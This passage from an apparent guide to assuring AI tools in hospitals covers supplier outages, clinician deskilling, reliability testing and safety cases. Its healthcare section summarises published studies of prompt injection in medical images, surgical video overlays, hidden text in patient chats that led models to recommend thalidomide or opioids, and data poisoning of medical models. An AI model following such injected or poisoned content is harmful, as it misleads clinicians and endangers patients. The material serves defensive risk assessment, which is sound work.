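0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

That is about nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times as long. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so making each assistant more reliable on its own would barely help. If both products used the same company's model, they would share far more than a tenth of their failures.

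The 1% figure is higher than ChatGPT's recorded downtime. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 incidents and about 22.5 hours of downtime in the 12 months to 3 September 2026, or 0.26% of the time. The tracker is unofficial, and its count would not include wrong answers that arrived at normal speed.

Competing suppliers can fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI first reported problems within an hour and a half of each other, according to ITPro. SpaceXAI, which runs the Grok chatbot, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic had earlier agreed to use all the computing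 capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis, so a shared cause for the Grok and Claude outages is plausible. However, eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* found that the companies' explanations did not settle the question. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error.

Another risk of the data centre deal is that Anthropic could lose the capacity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk reserving the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Musk would presumably decide whether that condition had been met. If the hospital's assistant ran on Claude, this risk would lie three contracts away, and the hospital's own contract would probably not mention it.

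Switching suppliers can spread a failure, because customers leaving a failed service may overload the one they move to. A routing change on 14 July 2026 sent too much ChatGPT traffic to part of the available capacity, and many requests failed for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).

A backup model from the same supplier protects against only some failures. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors affecting all of Anthropic's current models for 78 minutes. Switching from one Claude model to another would have been little help during that time.

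In June 2026, by contrast, a second Claude model would have been enough as a backup. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

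If the hospital's assistant had depended on Fable 5, with manual reading as the only fallback, the hospital would have lost 12 working days. The backlog would have reached 3,000 letters, about 90 of them urgent, and clearing it would have taken another 30 working days. An older Claude model might have kept the service running if the hospital had already tested it on referral letters.

The restored Fable 5 also had new safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that requests blocked by these safeguards would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital using a restored model should rerun its fixed set of letters before trusting the labels again, even if the model's name is the same.

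Manual reading can fail for the same reasons as the assistant. If clinicians open the letters through the hospital's referral system, a network fault will stop them as well. The hospital should therefore run at least one drill with the network off and the letters on paper.

### Whether people can still take over

A fallback also depends on staff keeping a skill they may rarely use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, setting those from the three months before its introduction against those from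 the three months after.

Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without its help, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had it.

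The study was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, published by Ynetnews, adds that Osmani doubted such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they behaved differently when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, which could be partly regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

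A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a modest decline.

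The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after they had removed the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any harmful effect may fade once doctors get used to working alone again. An outage is closer to the Polish situation, because staff lose the AI suddenly and have no time to readjust. If a doctor misses something, it makes little difference to the patient whether the doctor has lost the skill or only the habit of looking carefully. The evidence is thin, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and reading letters is a different task from spotting growths on a screen.

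In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of staff performance with and without it. This is particularly relevant to the hospital because its clinicians now see only the urgent pile and get little practice at picking an urgent letter out of hundreds of routine ones. Half-day failover drills would give them some of that practice.

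The team could measure how well clinicians sort letters by hand by testing them on old letters, then repeating the test with different letters a year later. Each round would need about 140 urgent letters to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% in the share of urgent letters clinicians recognise. Usually only 3% of letters are urgent, so clinicians would have to read nearly 4,700 to see that many, and the team would need to use a higher proportion of urgent ones. This may make clinicians more alert than on an ordinary day, so the test could overstate how well they would do in a real outage.

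## Deciding how much evidence is enough

After the attacks and drills, some of the hospital's test results will show no failures. The assistant may be perfect, or it may fail rarely and have been lucky. The more tests it passes without a failure, the lower its failure rate must be for luck to plausibly explain the result.

### What a clean test record shows

Let p be the chance that the assistant misses an urgent letter. If each letter is an independent trial, the chance of sorting n urgent letters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

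(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It produced the bound of one in 60 for the shadow run with 180 urgent letters. Stricter targets need far more letters:

| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent letters needed, with no miss | Days at 18 a day | Letters missed a year at that rate |
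|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 8 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 17 | 45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 166 | 4 or 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,664 | 1 every 2 years or so |

The last row amounts to about four and a half years if letters arrive every day of the week, and more than six and a half if they arrive only on the hospital's 250 working days a year. The table also understates the work, because clinicians would have to read about 100,000 letters to find 2,995 urgent ones in a live test, which would take them 5,000 hours.

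Showing that a system misses fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000 takes 2,995 urgent letters if it misses none, and about 4,740 if it misses one. Testers can't restart the count after a miss and report only the clean run that follows. A supplier also can't keep testing new versions until one passes, because if it tested 20 versions that each missed one urgent letter in 1,000, on average one would pass by chance.

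### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a much stricter target, for flight software whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such software would average 10 billion hours between failures, so testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

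Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

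They offer another way to read a clean record. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running at least as long again without failing. By that reasoning, after eight months without a missed letter, the hospital would have only an even chance of going another eight months without one.

The hospital's target is less demanding than an aircraft's. Testing can establish a miss rate below one in 1,000. A hospital willing to test for longer could establish a rate below about one in 10,000, but not much lower.

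### Getting further than testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a supplier's record elsewhere adds little evidence, which weakens the reply to these papers that nobody starts from complete ignorance. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A supplier whose assistants had worked at all eight previous hospitals would have a 90% chance of success at the ninth, provided that the ninth was similar.

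Testers can also run some systems much faster than they run in real life. Butler and Finelli found that if software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days to test. The referral assistant could similarly label thousands of old letters overnight. But testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than the test itself. Clinicians would need about 150 hours to read 2,995 old urgent letters once, and longer to settle disagreements. Simulated letters avoid this work, because whoever writes the letter decides how urgent it is. However, they may be clearer than the letters that busy GPs write.

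Redundancy helps less than it seems to, because two checks can miss the same letters, just as two assistants can go down at the same time. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. A letter with vague symptoms, for example, might mislead both the assistant and a second model. A second check still helps, and in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence of some gain over a single version. But to claim that the pair misses fewer than one urgent letter in 10,000, the hospital would have to measure how often both miss the same letter, which again takes 29,956 urgent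 letters.

The most useful response is to require less reliability from the software. Under UK nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection than that must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

At the hospital, the rule that the assistant may never lower a GP's urgency mark would have a similar effect. If GPs marked 90% of urgent letters, only about two a day would depend on the assistant. If it missed one in 100 of those, it would delay no more patients than an assistant that missed one in 1,000 of all urgent letters. The test would need 299 urgent letters that GPs had left unmarked. These are probably harder than average, so ordinary urgent letters would be a poor substitute. A live test would still take 166 days, because so few such letters arrive,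 but clinicians could label 299 from the archive in about 15 hours once they had found them.

### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three assumes that future letters come from the same source as the test letters. Suppose 4% of urgent letters arrive as poor scans and the assistant misses half of them, but the test used only clean text. The assistant could pass a test of any length and still miss one urgent letter in 50. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A clean record at another hospital is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will be reliable at this one.

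The letters also have to be independent. If 2,995 letters come from 50 GP practices, each with its own template, and the assistant handles either all the letters using a template or none of them, the hospital has in effect tested only 50 templates. The bound is then about 6% of templates, and one template that the assistant can't handle could affect every urgent patient at a practice.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. If one wording in a billion fools the assistant, ordinary letters will almost never contain it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The hospital therefore has to use adaptive red teaming and the repeated-attempt formula to estimate its exposure to attack, however many ordinary letters the assistant has sorted correctly.

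A change to the model resets the count. With a new version every three months, each version would handle about 1,125 urgent letters before being replaced, so live evidence could never establish a miss rate below about one in 375. Carrying the old record over would be unsafe, even if the update was meant to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software.

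Running the same letters through each new version solves part of this problem. But the supplier's systems receive the letters every time, and if the supplier trains on them, or adjusts the system's instructions until it passes, a good score will be weak evidence of how the system handles other letters. The hospital should forbid both practices in the contract and replace some of the letters before each test.

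### Joining claims, evidence and doubts

A bound of one in 1,000 is only as reliable as its assumptions, so the hospital needs to record both together. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The offshore oil and rail industries did the same after their own disasters.

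The writer of the case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test result or other record can support each. The writer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a framework that rests the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reader of such a case cannot tell whether the tests were hard enough to justify the claim.

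The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which researchers at the University of York developed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the service's safety requirements the model has to meet.
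2. **Requirements.** It turns these into measurable ones. "Urgent letters reach a clinician in time" might become "the model misses fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000, including poor scans".
3. **Data.** It specifies what the data must cover and prepares separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers build the model, test it and justify their choices.
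5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model within the whole service and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. It repeats this stage for every update.

At each stage the team fills in a template argument with the evidence it has gathered. The templates have places for assumptions and justifications, and they mark where a reader needs further reasons to trust the data or the training. The first template, for example, records the assumption that the safety requirements for the whole service are correct, because AMLAS does not check them. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for automatic braking.

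Checks at the data stage can reveal problems that a good test score hides. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients. In another of their examples, a model's error rate fell by 30%, with no change to the model, when three eye specialists settled the correct labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

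AMLAS mainly suits models that developers train once on labelled examples for a known purpose. The hospital's assistant uses another company's general-purpose language model, so the hospital cannot complete the data and learning stages. It can still complete the other four and record the missing two as a doubt. Habli and colleagues use a separate argument for general-purpose models, based on evaluations, independent audits and red teaming.

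### A case for the referral service

No test can prove that the hospital will always meet its impact tolerance of one working day, so it must decide how many exceptions it would accept. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at the existing system's performance, published standards and the views of people who know the setting. Suppose that clinicians who read every letter miss one urgent letter in 50. A test on only 149 letters could show that an assistant was at least as good, but the hospital would then be accepting up to 90 late letters a year. After hearing from patients and GPs, it chooses a limit of one missed urgent letter in 1,000.

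It writes down four acceptance criteria before testing starts:

- The assistant misses none of 2,995 urgent letters, or at most one of 4,740.
- It misses none of 299 urgent letters that arrived as poor scans.
- The urgent pile never exceeds the 60 letters that clinicians can read in a day, so the assistant can wrongly mark no more than about 7% of the other letters as urgent.
- In a failover drill, staff read every urgent letter within one working day.

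An overall result could still hide a weakness in a small specialty. A clinic with two urgent letters a week receives about 100 a year, so a year without a miss would only rule out a miss rate above 3%. Clinicians in that specialty should keep reading every letter.

The top claim is that, while this version of the assistant sorts outpatient referrals, fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000 waits longer than one working day. The case might support it like this, with invented results:

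| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One working day is soon enough | Review by specialists; a telephone route for emergencies | Some GPs may not know about the telephone route |
| The assistant recognises urgent letters | No misses among 2,995 old letters | The archive leaves out urgent letters that clinicians overlooked at the time, and specialists dispute some labels |
| Hidden text cannot lower a GP's mark | Software refused every attempt to do so | Hidden text could still affect letters that GPs left unmarked |
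| Clinicians can read the urgent pile each day | It stayed below 60 letters in a ten-day shadow run | The run did not cover winter or staff holidays |
| Staff can take over | They met the tolerance in a half-day drill | A longer outage could exceed the tolerance |

The case must also specify who can stop the assistant. Any clinician who reads the urgent pile should be able to stop it immediately, without asking a manager or the supplier. Restarting it should require a retest and the agreement of a named clinical safety lead. The contract should let the hospital stop the assistant without a financial penalty, because staff may otherwise hesitate to do so.

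For monitoring, clinicians read 30 letters a day from the "soon" and "routine" piles. If the assistant missed one urgent letter in 1,000, it would misfile one about every 56 working days, and the sample would catch about one in 20 of those. Clinicians would find a misfiled letter only about once in four years. If they find one in the first few months, the assistant is probably doing much worse than its target, so a single find should be enough reason to switch it off. A year of sampling that found none would be much less informative, because it would show only that the assistant missed fewer than about one urgent letter in 77.

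The hospital should also stop the assistant if more labels change in the morning run of 200 old letters than changed on any ordinary day of the trial. It should bring in extra readers if the urgent pile has more than 60 letters on two consecutive days.

Other events call for a retest even if nothing seems wrong:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or edited sorting instructions | Every result that depends on the labels | The full set of letters and the attack tests |
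| Scanner update | Results for paper letters | The 299 poor scans, scanned again from paper |
| New specialty or letter template | Whether the test letters resemble real ones | A test on letters from the new source |
| New published attack on the product | The attack results | Red teaming with the new method |
| Twelve months since the last full test | Whether drift has made the letters out of date | The full set, with recent letters added |

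The hospital and its supplier have to agree beforehand who will watch for these events. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a manufacturer will not always be on site, and that both sides need to be vigilant because deterioration can be hard to identify.

### When the case becomes paperwork

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Assurance cases are prone to this confirmation bias because the organisation that writes the case usually wants to sell or use the system. Feakins and colleagues describe the result as "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Habli and colleagues say the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted this danger.

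Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases, but they report an objection from Leveson and others that there is little robust evidence that the approach works in regulation. They accept that industries adopt it because it seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown its value. The hospital should therefore put most of its effort into the tests and drills, because it will learn something about the assistant from them whether or not anyone writes a case. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, goes further and argues that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

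Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case organises the collection of evidence from the start of development. They object that many cases for advanced AI argue that a finished system is safe because its developer tested it and found no problems. They say that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. They want developers to keep the case up to date until they retire the system, record hazards in a log, and name a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The hospital would therefore start the case before it signs a contract, while it can still ask for changes or decide not to buy.

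These remedies make it harder to neglect a safety case, but the same biased people could still be writing it. Some AI safety researchers suggest that reviewers should also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Even if both points are right, a short opposing argument could still find mistakes, and a hospital could try one with little effort.

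Long cases are also difficult to check. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. People still review cases mostly by hand, and the paper proposes using language models to help. These tools could suggest objections that a tired reviewer would miss, but they could also share the blind spots of the model under review. The hospital's case should be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. That person should come from outside the project, have no stake in the launch date, and have the authority to delay it.

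## Healthcare

Hospitals cannot keep outside material away from their AI systems, because referral letters, scans from other clinics and readings from sensors in patients' homes are part of ordinary care. Hospitals also learn of many AI mistakes late. Suppose a tool checks 40 scans a day, one scan in 50 shows a cancer, and after a bad update the tool misses half of the cancers. If the first missed patient comes back with symptoms six months later, the tool will have missed about 50 cancers by then. If a radiologist reread five of the "clear" scans each day, the hospital would find the first missed cancer after about 20 working days on average, by which time the tool would have missed about eight.

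Clinicians may not catch these mistakes, because a wrong answer from an AI system usually reads as smoothly as a right one. The Polish colonoscopy study also raised the possibility, still unproven, that doctors look less carefully once they are used to AI help. A threat model should therefore count "a clinician checks it" as a safeguard only if the hospital has measured how many planted errors its clinicians find.

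### How the steps apply to different tools

| Step | Diagnostic model that flags tumours | Assistant that suggests treatment | Tool that writes up consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to start from | A patient's cancer goes untreated | A patient takes a harmful drug | Later staff act on a false record |
| Material from outside | Scans from other clinics | Letters, web pages, patients' messages | Speech in the room, pasted letters |
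| Fault to inject | Scans from an unfamiliar machine | A letter with the wrong dose | A recording in which "no allergies" is hard to hear |
| Who might notice | A radiologist who reads every scan | The prescriber or a pharmacist | The clinician who signs the note |
| Fallback | Radiologists read scans unaided | Printed or offline prescribing guide | Clinicians type their own notes |

Tools that write to the record need an extra precaution because they can make outside text look like the hospital's own. Suppose a referral letter wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and the assistant copies it into the record. Later, a second tool reads the record and advises against the best antibiotic. The letter crossed a trust boundary when it arrived, but the record no longer shows this. The hospital should store the source next to every AI-written entry, and its other tools should treat entries from outside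 letters as outside text. To test this, staff could put a false statement in a letter about an invented patient and trace which tools repeat it.

### False messages in images and video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inserted instructions could make a model overlook cancer in medical images. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe the images, and added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an image shown before it, and some versions were faint or tiny. They made 594 attacks in total.

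| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models missed too many conspicuous tumours for any hospital to use them for this task. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. Attacks using faint or tiny text worked about as well as those using ordinary text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the Claude models. The researchers tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither defence helped three of the models, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

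An attacker could plausibly get the access this attack requires. Outside clinics send hospitals images on unprotected discs or through servers of varying security, and the attacker needs no access to the model. Few people would gain from hiding a stranger's tumour, but someone applying for life insurance might want their own scan to look healthy. The hospital could use software to search incoming images for text and send any with unexpected wording to a person for review.

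Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 short clips of surgical video and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the abdomen. An overlay in the corner of the picture showed a false result, for example "Status: No bleeding detected". When the overlay stayed on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65% to 24%. An overlay in only the first frame had a smaller effect, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71%.

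False alarms were just as easy to cause. On clips without bleeding, an overlay that reported bleeding cut the accuracy of the model Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. An overlay disguised as an equipment readout barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o4-mini did as badly as it had with the obvious version, detecting bleeding in 50% rather than 80% of the clips that showed it.

These overlays were false statements rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. The same failure could occur without an attacker, because a newer model may copy a mistaken result that an older bleeding detector displays on the same screen. A hospital could test for this by showing the newer model footage with real but incorrect readouts.

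The access is harder to get than in the study of cancer images. An attacker would need access to the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model, which normally means breaking into the network or a supplier, or working for the network's operator or the supplier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how often such attacks occur. They tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2025 and used only ten clips for most tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

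### Dangerous advice in a chat

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) reports the highest attack success rate. The researchers simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half of the conversations included an attack, in which their software added hidden text to the patient's message partway through. The 12 scenarios included a pregnant woman with nausea and a person with a tension headache. In the more dangerous scenarios, the hidden text cited invented research or guidelines.

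The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later. Of the 108 attacks, 45 promoted red ginseng, and all of these succeeded. The other 63 promoted opioids and other dangerous drugs, and 57 succeeded. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

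The researchers then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It worked in all five runs on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show that the attack was possible, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. No clinician took part, so the study does not show how much of this advice a doctor or pharmacist would have stopped.

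An attacker would need to alter messages on their way to the model, perhaps through a malicious browser extension of the kind criminals already distribute. But an extension that can rewrite a patient's question can usually rewrite the answer on the screen too, in which case a more resistant model would not protect the patient. A hospital can block unapproved extensions on its own computers but not on patients' devices, so the threat is greater for chatbots that patients use at home. The study also gives reason for concern about assistants that read letters or web pages, which could contain invented research without any tampering in the browser, though Lee and colleagues did not test this route.

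### Poisoned medical knowledge

An attacker could also corrupt a model before the hospital buys it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words and parts of words) in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard tests for medical language models.

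In one version of a data-poisoning attack, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The effect is fairly small, but a hospital that relied on the standard tests would not have detected it. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the much larger 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The researchers did not carry out this larger attack.

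The attack costs little to try and needs no special access, because anyone can publish a web page. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, describes how someone could hide false articles in a page's invisible code and time them for when developers collect text from the web. But the experiment put the misinformation straight into a copy of the dataset. A real attacker's pages would also have to be collected and get past any filtering by the developer, so nobody outside the developer can say how likely the attack is to work.

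Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful content in their test. The scores they report imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm, and the proportion would be higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer.

Poisoning is more powerful when an attacker controls the data that a hospital uses to adapt a model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, adapted GPT-4o with either clean or poisoned answers to questions about real patients' notes. The clean version recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and a dangerous drug combination in 0.5%, compared with 20.4% and 60.2% for the poisoned version. The two versions scored within four percentage points of each other in eight of nine comparisons on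 medical question sets. In the ninth, the poisoned version scored 6.5 points lower, so some of the damage was visible in the scores.

This attack needs many poisoned examples, which an insider or a supplier could provide but an ordinary outsider could not. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) assumes an attacker with even more access, who already controls the model file. It reports planting false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

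A good score on a general medical test is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. Hospitals should also ask the model about their own most dangerous decisions, such as which drugs to avoid in pregnancy, and repeat the questions after every update. This would probably miss a backdoor, but it could find the broader changes that Yang and colleagues produced.

### A sepsis model that failed without an attacker

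All these attacks took place in laboratories, but a sepsis model that performed poorly without any attack reached hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis early.

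Independent researchers later measured how well the sepsis model ranked patients by risk. Their usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning at that point adds little.

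Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Visits with an alert that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
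|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But at Michigan, the new version would have alerted staff on roughly 6,000 visits to find about 800 cases of sepsis, and would have missed more than 500 others. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against using the score at that stage. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases rather than 60%.

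One hospital should not copy another's alert threshold, because a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally and limit repeated alerts, for example by silencing them for eight hours after the first. A hospital that silences alerts should check that staff do not miss patients who get worse during that time.

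Health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital with limited time should therefore test a tool's accuracy on its own patients before running an elaborate exercise on hidden text in scans. That exercise should follow soon after, because a model that is accurate on ordinary patients may still be easy to deceive.

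### A published threat model

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system. Sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen at home, and a phone app sends the readings to a medical institution. The institution builds and runs its own model, which uses the readings to make predictions for doctors and patients.

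Jaal and Bahsi's diagram shows ten processes, two data stores, 25 data flows and two outside parties, the patient and the doctor. STRIDE lists different threats for each type of component, so the way an analyst draws a component affects which threats they consider. Earlier studies drew the model as an outside party, for which STRIDE lists only spoofing and repudiation. Jaal and Bahsi draw the store of finished models as a data store, which also prompts the analyst to consider whether someone could tamper with a model or steal it.

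They then divide the diagram into six zones and look for threats where data crosses between them. For example, the institution's main system sends patient data to the model. An attacker could alter the data to cause a wrong prediction, read it in transit or flood the model with requests. They identify 18 threats, eight specific to machine learning and ten conventional.

The paper usefully lists ways to attack the model, but it describes clinical harm only in general terms, such as inaccurate diagnoses or risks to patient safety. It does not rank the threats or cover how to choose defences, so a team cannot use it to decide whether a leaked reading or a changed diagnosis matters more.

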